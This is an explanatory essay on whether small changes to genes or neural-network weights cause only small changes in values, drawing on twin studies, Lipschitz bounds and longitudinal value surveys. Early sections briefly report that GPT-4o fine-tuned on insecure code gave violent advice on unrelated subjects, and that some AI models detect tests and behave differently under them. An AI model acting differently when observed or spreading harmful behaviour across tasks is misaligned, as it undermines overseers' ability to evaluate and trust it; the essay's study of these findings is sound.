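# Do small changes to a mind's makeup produce only small changes in its values?

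## The question and what "small" means

A mind's values depend on its makeup, meaning the physical or computational structure that produces its behaviour, such as genes, brain tissue or the numbers inside a neural network. People often assume that a small change to this makeup, whether in a person or an artificial intelligence (AI), will change the values only slightly. A doctor who prescribes a drug for a tremor does not expect it to change the patient's priorities. A company that retrains an AI model for a new job usually expects the model's other behaviour to stay the same.

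Jack Yufe and Oskar Stohr, identical twins from Trinidad, were six months old when their parents split up in 1933. Jack stayed with their father, grew up Jewish and served in the Israeli navy. Oskar went to Germany with their Catholic mother and joined the Hitler Youth. Decades later, the brothers entered a University of Minnesota study of separated twins. *Jack Yufe dies at 82* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the psychologist Thomas Bouchard found them strikingly similar in temperament and rate of speech. Both read books from back to front and enjoyed startling people with a loud sneeze. Both had a hot temper and learned never to talk about politics or religion, according to the Associated Press obituary *Jack Yufe, half of famous twin duo raised apart, dies*.

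By contrast, a narrow change to a language model had unexpectedly broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks to make it write insecure code, and the retrained model sometimes gave violent advice on subjects unrelated to programming, according to Nature Asia's press release *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026).

Whether either case counts against the assumption depends on what one measures. The twins had almost the same genes, but their brains had decades of separate experience in which to diverge. Yufe thought the experience made the difference, and told the psychologist Nancy Segal: "If we had been switched, I would have taken Oskar's place for sure." GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples, which is few by the standards of the field, but that number doesn't show how much the model changed internally.

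The assumption also bundles together three links:

- from makeup to values
- from values to choices
- from choices to outcomes

Each link can hold or fail without the others. Two voters with almost the same values may choose opposite parties. Their votes usually don't change the result, but in a tied election one of them decides it. Evidence about one link therefore doesn't settle the other two, and a large change early in the chain can end up having no effect on the world.

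### Weights, training and reward

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines model weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Large models have billions of weights. The weights are the model's makeup in the most literal sense, because anyone who copies them and the code that runs them has copied the model.

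Training sets a model's weights, starting from random numbers. The model predicts the next fragment of some text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the model writes fluent prose and working code.

Developers then do what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training, which includes refining a model for specific tasks. One common form is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller, usually specialised, set of examples. Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o. To save computing power, developers often leave the original weights frozen and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that shifts the network's calculations. The rank of an adapter is the number of independent directions of change it allows.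 A rank-1 adapter can push a layer of the network along a single direction, with varying strength, while a rank-8 adapter can combine eight directions.

Post-training also relies heavily on reward, a numerical score for something the model has done. The score may come from a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Training then changes the model's makeup by adjusting its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If developers reward polite answers, polite answers become more common, but developers need further evidence to show that the model has acquired a general disposition towards politeness rather than a habit limited to the situations it trained on.

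### Values and the evidence for them

Values are lasting dispositions to rank outcomes and ways of acting. This definition excludes passing moods and single outbursts, and it applies to a language model whether or not the model feels anything. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so researchers infer values from questionnaires, judgements about particular cases and behaviour, all of which can mislead.

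Personality researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to look good. Some questionnaires include a "lie" scale to catch respondents who give the socially desirable reply, according to *Missing compared to what?*, an article on heritability research. People also answer carelessly, or differently from one week to the next. The standard twin model puts everything that makes identical twins differ into a single category, and *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled*, a study with Norwegian survey data, points out that this category includes measurement error. This matters for the first link because measurement error makes values look less tied to makeup than they are. In *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, for example, Australian identical twins correlated at 0.60 (men) and 0.64 (women) on a scale of conservatism, and the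 shortfall from a perfect 1 reflects both real disagreement and measurement error.

Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of values. Oskar Stohr joined the Hitler Youth to survive, and his grandmother had warned him never to reveal that his father was Jewish, so his membership is poor evidence of what he believed. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by AAP, says that some AI models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Even honest, consistent behaviour can have different causes. *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world*, from the Max Planck Society, describes research comparing how people and AI models judge the similarity of objects. People relied mainly on what an object is and what they know about it, while the models relied more on shape and colour, even where they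 seemed to recognise objects just as people do. Two minds that agree on every question in a test may therefore still disagree on questions outside it.

### Smooth relations can be steep

A relation is smooth if a small enough change in the input gives only a small change in the output, with no jumps. Mathematicians call this continuity. A Lipschitz bound is a stronger property: a guarantee that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For two makeups *a* and *b*, the bound reads

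|V(a) − V(b)| ≤ L·d(a,b)

V(a) is a score for the values of the mind with makeup *a*, for instance its position on a 100-point scale of political attitudes. The term d(a,b) is the distance between the two makeups, and L is the fixed multiple. (Where values need more than one number, a distance between two sets of values takes the place of the left-hand side.)

How much a small change in makeup can alter a mind's values depends on L. Suppose two makeups are 0.01 apart on some scale. If L is 100, their scores can differ by at most one point. If L is 10,000, they can differ by 100 points, the full range of scores. Neither relation contains a jump, so anyone able to make small enough changes could shift the score gradually in both cases. But someone whose tools can't make changes smaller than 0.01 may find that the score behaves much like a switch when L is 10,000.

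Values can also jump without changing much. If they moved in steps of half a point, they would jump at every step, and hardly anyone would notice. So "no jumps" and "only small changes" are different claims, and an argument that assumes that a slightly altered mind has slightly altered values needs the claim about small changes.

The no-jumps claim is easy to establish for a neural network. The usual operations inside a network are continuous, so its output probabilities shift gradually as the weights do. Useful bounds on how much the output can change are much harder to get. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, while limiting a Lipschitz bound on how strongly the output can respond to changes in the input. With the bound below 10, a model of 145 million weights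 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. An ordinary model of that kind reached 39.4%. To match it, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is so large that it rules out practically nothing.

Newhouse and colleagues calculated the astronomical bound by combining the worst cases of the separate components, because computing the true constant is intractable for large networks. Real inputs came nowhere near that worst case, so the bound doesn't show that the network was wildly unstable. On one batch of 393,000 text fragments, the largest internal signal in this model was 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. The bound concerns changed inputs, but changed weights raise the same difficulty, because a change in an early layer affects the output only through the later ones. There is therefore no guarantee that small changes have small effects, and only experiments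 can show how steeply the output actually changes.

Smoothness is almost meaningless for DNA. If distance is the number of changed letters, the smallest possible change is one letter, and we can't shrink it further to make its effect smaller. The only useful question is how much effect a one-letter change can have.

### Choosing a distance measure

A distance measure is a rule for determining how far apart two makeups or two sets of values are. Without one, "small" has no meaning, and the same two minds can be close under one measure and far apart under another.

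The simplest way to measure a change is to count the altered parts. By this measure, identical twins differ only very slightly. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* cites an estimate, based mostly on 381 pairs, that twins differ on average by about 5.2 early mutations in a genome of some three billion letters. The number ranges from none to more than 100.

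Yet changing one letter of a gene can have a disproportionately large effect on conduct. *Investigation of Electrostatic Effects on Enyzme Catalysis* describes five men in a Dutch family with a history of impulsive aggression, arson and attempted rape. Each carried a T in place of a C at one point in a gene called *MAOA*, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down several of the brain's chemical messengers. The altered letter turned the code for one of the enzyme's building blocks into a stop signal, so the men's cells stopped making the enzyme before it was complete. Doctors call the condition Brunner syndrome. This evidence comes from a single family, and impulsive violence may reflect weak restraint more than unusual values.

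Similarly, researchers at Apple found that removing one weight from Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion, leaves it unable to produce meaningful text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the critical one, has little effect. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in all five models where they removed the weights at the positions already published. In five other models they chose the weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. So neither the number of weights removed nor their size is a good guide to how much the model will change.

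The same team's training experiments are more damaging still to the idea of counting. They worked with a small model, OLMo-1B, which started at 61% on a test of four-choice questions:

| What they trained | Weights trained | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 largest weights | 100 | 25% (chance level) |
| Randomly chosen weights in the layers that hold most of the critical ones | 4,096 | 64% |
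| A rank-8 adapter | 2.1 million | about 67% |

The adapter was the largest intervention by number of weights, more than 20,000 times the size of the smallest, yet it improved the model while the smallest wrecked it. These effects are not changes of values, because a model that produces gibberish or guesses at random has lost the ability to rank anything. But they show that altering only a few weights does not by itself guarantee a small effect.

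A more refined rule measures the straight-line distance between two networks, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how well this works. They copied a network at a chosen point in training, disturbed one copy, and trained both on identical data in identical order. In image classifiers, altering one weight at the start of training reliably sent the copies to different solutions. The same disturbance later in training did not, so the timing of a change can matter as much as its size.

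Kwok and colleagues then compared weight distance with how much the error rises along the straight path from one set of weights to the other, a test of whether two networks have reached the same solution. The two measures rose together in the small image classifiers but showed little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. The experiments concerned ordinary tasks, not values, but they suggest that networks with similar weights may not function alike.

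The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a deeper version of this difficulty in a debate about how precisely an AI system would have to capture human values. Wentworth argued that distance is not defined in advance. Some things are close together in a network's internal representation and others are far apart, and two things that are close in human concepts may be far apart there. More worryingly, two descriptions of what people value may be close together in the network but seem disastrously different to a person.

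Researchers can measure such a mismatch with pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe a test in which people and vision models choose the odd one out of three images. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they attend more to superficial features such as background colour and texture. The underlying paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), attributes the gap to the models capturing only part of the hierarchy of human concepts, which runs from fine distinctions to coarse ones. Retraining the models on human-like judgements narrowed the gap, moving their representations of two dog pictures closer together and those of an owl and a truck further apart.

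That result is encouraging, but it drew on millions of human judgements about which objects belong together, and it is much less clear what the equivalent collection for values would contain. Wentworth had conceded that vision models with richer training data might come to share the human concept of a tree, but doubted that the same would hold for values, where people do not know the right measure even for themselves.

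To test whether small changes to a mind's makeup produce only small changes in its values, researchers must choose how to measure the size of a change before they look at the result. If they measured it by the difference in values, any change with a large effect would count as large, and the assumption would be true by definition. In practice, researchers mostly report how much they did to a mind, such as the dose of a drug, the number of letters changed, or the number of training examples. They often don't measure how much the makeup itself changed, which is a separate quantity.

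### Two neighbouring claims

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse with the question of how a mind's makeup affects its values. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimises very hard will be poor by the other's standards. It concerns how a given difference in values affects choices and outcomes. "Extremely non-convergent reflection" is the claim that two agents with slightly different preferences and convictions would still differ at least somewhat after thinking everything through. Either could be true without the other. For example, reflection might bring a wide range of people to the same values, even if any small difference that survived would be ruinous under extreme optimisation. Both claims start from minds that already have preferences, so they leave open how much a changed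 gene or a changed weight alters those preferences.

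## Genes and values: what twin studies show

Identical twins start life with almost the same DNA, so they are the closest natural example of two minds with slightly different makeups. A single pair, such as Jack Yufe and Oskar Stohr, proves little because their story can fit almost any view of how genes shape values. Behavioural geneticists therefore compare thousands of pairs.

### How the method works

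Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg that splits, while fraternal twins develop from two separately fertilised eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants on which people differ. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together. If identical twins agree more than fraternal twins do, and nothing else makes them more alike, the extra agreement must come from their greater genetic similarity.

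The method splits the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability, written h², is the share that researchers statistically attribute to genetic differences. The shared environment, c², is whatever else makes twins in one family alike, such as their parents' opinions. The unshared environment, e², is the remainder, which includes separate friends, illnesses and luck, as well as careless questionnaire answers.

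Researchers work out the shares from two correlations, one for identical twins (rMZ, for monozygotic) and one for fraternal twins (rDZ, for dizygotic). A correlation of 0 means that twins are no more alike than strangers, and 1 means that each twin's score perfectly predicts the other's. Identical twins have all of the genetic share and all of the shared environment in common, so rMZ = h² + c². Fraternal twins have only half of the genetic share in common, so rDZ = h²/2 + c². Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves half of h², which gives three formulas named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

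- h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- c² = 2rDZ − rMZ
- e² = 1 − rMZ

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, applied these formulas to a large American survey of twins, most of whom the survey team had found through Virginia birth records and an association of retired people. The twins saw 28 short phrases, such as "death penalty" or "women's liberation", and answered "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". Each conservative answer added a point to a twin's score and each liberal answer took one away. The scores of 2,107 identical pairs correlated at 0.65 and those of 1,384 fraternal pairs at 0.43. Heritability is therefore 2 × (0.65 − 0.43) = 0.44, the shared environment 2 × 0.43 − 0.65 = 0.21, and the unshared environment 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. (The published values are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.35, because the researchers calculated them before rounding.)

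### Political attitudes

The same sums for single questions give quite different answers:

| Topic | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | h² | c² | e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School prayer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Pacifism | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| Death penalty | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

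The negative share for pacifism is impossible and shows that the formulas give rough estimates. Still, identical twins agreed more than fraternal twins on all 28 phrases. Heritability averaged 0.32, twice the average for the shared environment.

Party affiliation is the exception, because it runs in families mainly through upbringing. Alford and colleagues compare it to religious denomination, since the children of Methodists tend to be Methodists even though no gene makes them Methodist.

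No gene could have evolved to produce opinions on nuclear power or school busing, which were issues for only a generation or two. In *Not by Twins Alone*, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues suggest that genes instead influence more basic tendencies, such as how sensitive people are to threats or how they see outsiders, and that a society's current disputes turn these tendencies into opinions. On that account, the same genes could lead to different opinions in another country or century.

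Their study used the same Virginia survey and added the twins' parents, spouses, and siblings, for about 30,000 adults in all. They corrected two weaknesses of the simple formulas. First, the formulas don't account for people's tendency to marry those who agree with them. Spouses' scores on the 28 phrases correlated at 0.647, compared with 0.227 for height and almost zero for extraversion. When parents resemble each other genetically, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, so the formulas underestimate heritability. Second, the formulas don't account for measurement error. Nearly 4,000 twins aged 50 or over answered the same questions again about two years later, and the team used the changes in their answers to separate error from the real effects of experience.

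With both corrections, Hatemi and colleagues put the heritability of the overall score at 0.58 for men and 0.34 for women. For party affiliation it was only 0.13 and 0.10. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that an earlier analysis of the Virginia data found 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. Three analyses of one survey thus produced figures from 0.34 to 0.65, and the choice of statistical model accounts for much of the spread. *Political Attitude and Fertility* gives a similar range, 0.30 to 0.64, for twin studies that used various measures in different cultures. Genetic differences seem to account for a substantial part of the variation in political attitudes, but I would not rely on these figures even to one decimal place.

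### Do identical twins just lead more similar lives?

The method depends on the equal-environments assumption, which holds that the surroundings of identical twins are no more alike, in ways that affect the trait, than those of fraternal twins. Critics doubt this because identical twins more often share a bedroom and friends, and people may treat them as a unit. If that treatment also makes their politics more alike, the estimate of genetic influence will include an effect of upbringing.

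Researchers have several replies to the objection that identical twins are more alike because they are treated more alike. Parents are often wrong about which kind of twins they have, and among pairs whose parents believe they are identical, those who really are identical are still more alike. Twins who see each other more often do not have more similar attitudes; Alford and colleagues cite a slight negative correlation. In adolescence, identical twins are no closer in their political attitudes than fraternal twins, and the difference appears only after they leave home. If parents' treatment caused the difference, we would expect to see it while the twins still lived with them.

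Twins who grew up apart provide a more direct check. Thomas Bouchard's team, which studied Yufe and Stohr, gave such twins the 28-item scale and estimated a heritability of 0.56, well within the range for twins raised together. But separated twins are rare, and they still shared a womb and usually a culture.

Hatemi and colleagues compared fraternal twins with ordinary siblings. Fraternal twins are no closer genetically than other siblings, but they are the same age and go through childhood together. If being treated alike affected political attitudes, fraternal twins should agree more than siblings born years apart. In 56 tests, run separately for men and women, the team found a significant effect of being twins in six, where chance alone would produce about three. This is good evidence against a general "twin effect", although the tests could miss the effects of treatment that only identical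 twins receive, such as being mistaken for each other. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations on new data and also found little support for them. Unequal environments may well inflate the heritability estimates somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for them entirely.

### Moral judgements

A reaction to the words "property tax" is a thin measure of anyone's values. Moral questionnaires come closer, and their results are more contested.

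Much of the dispute concerns moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop. The theory traces moral judgement to at least five basic concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity. The political scientist Kevin Smith and four colleagues measured these concerns in Australian twins around 2008 and around 2010. The twins' scores changed considerably between the two surveys, and they found little evidence that the concerns were heritable.

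Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, blamed the questionnaire. The first survey had two questions for each concern, and three of its ten questions were among the worst that Haidt's group had ever tried. In data from 28,596 people, the two-question scales had an average reliability (how consistently their questions measure the same thing, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full scales.

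Smith's team had defended the short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with longer ones, but the longer scales contained the same questions. Haidt generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

Bad measurement explains part of the low result, but probably not all of it. Random error shrinks heritability roughly in proportion to reliability, so a moral concern with a true heritability of 0.5 should still have shown about 0.27 on the two-question scales. The second survey used a better, 20-question form, for which the expected figure is about 0.35. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (Smith and Hatemi, 2020) reanalysed the data and deliberately tilted the analysis in favour of finding heritability, for example by dropping questions on which fraternal twins agreed as much as identical ones.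 The estimates were still at most 0.14 from the short form and 0.24 from the longer one, and models without any genetic influence fitted equally well.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) found much stronger evidence that moral concerns are heritable, using two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They estimated the heritability of broad factors underlying several concerns at once, which filters out much of the error in single scales. Heritability was 49% for concern about individuals (harm and fairness) and 66% for concern about the group (loyalty, authority and sanctity). It was 40% for a general factor, how much people care about morality overall. However, three of the five separate concerns showed no significant genetic influence of their own. Twin data thus support two or three broad heritable moral tendencies better than five distinct ones. Zakharin and Bates note that their questionnaires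 were also short, so they may have missed finer distinctions.

Smith and Hatemi gave twins moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. They found consistent, significant heritability in the answers, whereas the moral foundations questions had shown almost none. They also note earlier work in which answers to such dilemmas were only weakly related to people's other utilitarian beliefs, so it isn't obvious which value the dilemmas measure.

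Timothy Bates, Zakharin's co-author, later studied utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes the results from 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. Heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence, which means caring about everyone's well-being equally, and 42% for instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate, so genes that incline someone to care about strangers don't generally also incline them to sacrifice one person to save five, even though utilitarian philosophers would recommend both.

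### Why heritability does not measure sensitivity

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a particular population comes from genetic differences. It doesn't measure how strongly values respond to genes, and it can change even if everyone's genes stay the same. Suppose genetic differences contribute 40 units of variation in some attitude and everything else contributes 60, for a heritability of 40%. If schools and families became more alike and the non-genetic variation fell to 30 units, heritability would rise to 57%, even though the effect of each gene had not changed.

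A trait can also depend entirely on genes and have almost no heritability. Genes build human legs, but most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or illness, so genetic differences explain little of the variation in the number of legs. The same could be true of values. If nearly all people care about their children because of genes that nearly all people carry, those genes will barely affect the results of a twin study, but disabling one of them might have a terrible effect.

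Why people differ in personality and how a personality comes to exist are separate questions, and *Missing compared to what?* gives an example of how different their answers can be. In a book on twins and personality, Lindon Eaves and colleagues described an "overwhelming and consistent pattern" of genetic influence. Twenty-four years later, one of them wrote that the structure of personality is not the immediate consequence of either genetic or environmental factors. Both statements can be true, because the first is about differences between people and the second is about how a personality forms.

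### How far apart are identical twins?

Twin correlations are more useful for this question as a measure of how much two people who started with nearly the same genes typically differ in their values.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or spread, of σ. The difference between two strangers' scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2. For twins whose scores correlate at r, it is σ√(2(1 − r)). The average gap is proportional to this standard deviation, so the average gap between twins is √(1 − r) times the average gap between strangers. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 71% of the gap between strangers, rather than half.

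For the 28-item political score, the formula gives:

| Pair | Correlation | Average gap, compared with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 100% |
| Fraternal twins | 0.43 | 75% |
| Identical twins | 0.65 | 59% |
| Spouses | 0.65 | 59% |

Identical twins differ politically about as much as a husband and wife do. If one picked a pair of identical twins and a pair of strangers at random, the twins would differ more than the strangers about one time in three.

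Part of that gap is measurement error. On school prayer, the estimates by Hatemi and colleagues imply that removing error would reduce the gap between identical twins from 59% to about 48% of the gap between strangers. For the overall score, it would reduce the gap to around 15%. That last figure is probably too low. The researchers counted every change of answer over two years as error, including real changes of mind, and only older twins had answered twice. The true gap in overall political outlook must lie between 15% and 59%, and the data do not narrow that range much.

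Even if the gap between identical twins' values is at the top of the range, the small genetic differences between them, a handful of early mutations, must typically account for only a small part of it, because decades of separate experience and accidents of brain development also contribute. We can't infer from the gap how a small change to the brain would affect values, because adult twins' brains have long since diverged.

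### Many small effects and a few large ones

Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants, mostly single letters, to see whether people who carry each one score differently on average. Hatemi led one on political ideology that pooled several groups of people, and no variant passed the threshold for statistical significance. Since twin studies of the same trait find substantial heritability, the most likely explanation is that the genetic influence is spread over thousands of variants, each with an effect too small to detect in a sample of that size.

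As a rough calculation, suppose that 1,000 variants with equal effects, each present in half of all gene copies, together account for 40% of the variation in some value. Changing one copy of one variant would then move a person by about 0.03 standard deviations, or less than half a point on a scale like IQ. About 40 such changes, all in the same direction, would cover the average distance between two strangers. With 10,000 variants, each change would have about a third of the effect. For common variants, then, small changes to a mind's makeup do seem to have small effects on its values.

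A genetic difference may affect more than one value, however. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* that political personality shares genetic influences with trust and altruism. A variant that slightly shifts someone's politics may therefore slightly shift their trust in other people too.

The calculation also assumes that the effects of genes add up. The psychologist David Lykken argued that some traits depend on a whole configuration of genes, so that changing any one of them removes the trait. He called this emergenesis, and used it to explain why extraordinary talent can appear in an unremarkable family and then vanish. Suppose someone has a disposition that requires ten particular variants, and a sibling has an even chance of sharing each one. An identical twin will have all ten, but a fraternal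 twin has only about a one in a thousand chance of having them all. Identical twins should therefore be very similar in emergenic traits, while other relatives should show almost no similarity.

Political attitudes do not show this pattern. On school prayer, identical female twins correlated at 0.66, fraternal female twins at 0.46, sisters at 0.44, and mothers and daughters at 0.47. Hatemi and colleagues found that, across their questions, other close relatives were generally about half as similar as identical twins, which is what additive genetic effects predict. Personality traits, by contrast, do show signs that genes interact. The evidence on attitudes isn't conclusive, because a shared upbringing also makes relatives alike and can hide such interactions. A survey of ordinary opinions would also miss rare and extreme dispositions, where Lykken's idea seems most plausible.

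Rare variants with large effects, like the single changed DNA letter behind Brunner syndrome, are a more serious exception. Population studies can barely detect them. If one person in 50,000 carried a variant that shifted some value by three standard deviations, enough to move an average person beyond 99.8% of the population, it would account for about 0.02% of the variation, too little to change a twin study's heritability estimate.

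## How values change over a life

Besides twins, a single person's life offers another natural test. A person's genes barely change between 20 and 70, but the brain keeps changing as learning alters the connections between its cells and ageing slowly thins its tissue. If small physical changes could easily overturn someone's values, such reversals would be common, and a person's answers about their values at 25 would barely help predict their answers at 55.

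Surveys that follow people for years measure their values but rarely their brains, so the test has to use elapsed time as a proxy for the amount of physical change. The proxy is imperfect, because a brain probably changes more in a year at 16 than in a year at 46. The test also covers only ordinary change in mostly healthy people, which leaves out dementia and other brain damage.

### Schwartz's circle

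Many of these surveys use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It holds that people everywhere share the same ten basic values and differ in how they rank them. The ten fall into four groups:

| Group | Values | Common goal |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | A safe and predictable world |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Exploring, creating and taking risks |
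| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of others, near and far |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | A strong position in society |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Conservation is opposite openness to change, and self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement. A child who sticks to an opinion that the other children reject is acting on self-direction and will find it hard to act on conformity at the same time.

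One questionnaire asks people to rate 57 terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Another describes fictitious people and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Both measure how important a value is compared with the person's other values.

Changes in values also tend to follow the circle. *The Structure of Value Change*, which combines four longitudinal studies, found that compatible values move in the same direction and conflicting ones in opposite directions. Someone who comes to care more about status will probably come to care less about the welfare of strangers. A change in one value therefore usually brings changes in others, which the circle makes fairly predictable.

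### People keep their places while the average moves

Values can be stable in two senses. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, which measures how well they keep their positions relative to one another. Mean-level stability is how little the group's average changes. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount between 20 and 60, rank-order stability would be 1 even though everyone had changed. The average can also stay the same while individuals swap ranks, so researchers need to report both measures.

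Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals. Rank-order stability (r) averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. By the formula used earlier for twins, √(1 − r), the typical gap between a person's values and their values four years earlier was 56% of the gap between strangers in the first interval and 48% in the second. Measurement error accounts for much of that gap. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power also became more important to people, and achievement became less important.

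Values seem to become more stable with age. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people in New Zealand aged 25 to 75 for three years and called their priorities "highly stable". The exception to the age trend was conservation among women, which was most stable at about 50 and less so afterwards.

Three years is too short to reveal slow drift. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two much longer German panels. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when they were 28 on average, to 2017. The other, which ran until 2016, covered 19,566 people from the general population who were 21 on average in 1990. In both panels, all four groups of values kept changing up to age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose, and self-enhancement fell.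 Openness to change fell in the general population but followed a curve among the activists.

The general survey predates Schwartz's questionnaires and measured conservation by asking how important people found a happy partnership and having children. A 35-year-old who rates having children as more important than they did at 21 may simply have become a parent, without coming to respect tradition more. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and tradition, so their rise in conservation is better evidence that this value grew.

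Values keep changing after 40, though more slowly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. Their values kept shifting until late adulthood, with the largest shifts among the young. An earlier analysis of the same Dutch panel included only the 1,599 people who answered every survey. This could have biased the sample, because people who fill in questionnaires for 12 years may have unusually strong social values.

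Researchers can study many more people by surveying different age groups once than by following the same people over time. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) compared 80,814 people this way. At the broadest level, according to PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age*, older people put more weight on conservation, and younger people on openness and self-enhancement. When the values were split into twenty narrower ones, such as curiosity and creativity, the age patterns became more complicated and sometimes contradicted the broad ones.

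A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation. Today's 75-year-olds may value tradition because they are old or because they grew up in a more traditional society. In New Zealand, older respondents rated conservation and self-transcendence more highly than younger ones did, yet according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, the average respondent's ratings of both fell over the three years. Ratings of openness and self-enhancement also fell, so people may just have become less inclined to give high ratings. But conservation rose among the people followed in the German panels, which suggests that ageing accounts for at least part of the pattern.

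In an American study, *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) surveyed 864 adults up to four times, a year apart, about self-interest, materialism and concern for the community. Older people were less self-interested and materialistic than younger ones, and individuals also became less so as they aged. People's rankings relative to one another on these values were nearly as stable as rankings on personality traits.

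*Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* followed middle-aged adults for nine years with a different questionnaire, the List of Values, and found correlations over time of only 0.13 to 0.23. Average scores showed no trend. If those correlations reflected real change, people's values would shift far more in middle age than in their twenties, which contradicts every other panel here. A noisy questionnaire is the more likely explanation.

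### Who is most likely to change?

Children's values change faster than adults', which makes it easier to study what comes before a change. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) combined 13 samples from seven cultures, totalling 7,126 children and adolescents. They calculated how well each child's first set of answers fitted Schwartz's circle. A child who rates both obedience and independence as supremely important, for instance, fits it badly.

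Children with less coherent values showed more change in their values in later surveys, and the strength of this link did not depend on age. The link was stronger when the researchers compared children's values with the typical pattern in their own sample rather than with Schwartz's theoretical circle.

If that is right, the same experience will change some people's values much more than others', so L, the Lipschitz bound on how sensitive values are to change, would differ from mind to mind. But careless answers could produce some of the same pattern. A child who ticks boxes at random will look incoherent in the first survey and changeable in the second. The team reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by fitting growth curves to three or more surveys where it could. The pattern may also differ in adults, whose values have had longer to settle.

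### What if drift compounded?

Suppose that people's scores on some value correlate at 0.6 over three years. This is realistic for questionnaires, since Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average of 0.56 over one to two years. If each three-year period changed people independently of the last, the correlation would shrink by the same factor every time. Thirty years contain ten such periods, so

r(30 years) = 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

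A 55-year-old's values would then be no closer to the ones they held at 25 than to a stranger's. Each change would be small, but together the changes would replace the person's values completely.

Real people keep far more of their values than that. In the 1930s, the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly gave engaged couples a questionnaire on six values, then surveyed them again 20 years later. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reports that correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.32 for social values to 0.60 for religious ones. If the correlation had been multiplied by 0.6 every three years, it would have fallen to 0.03.

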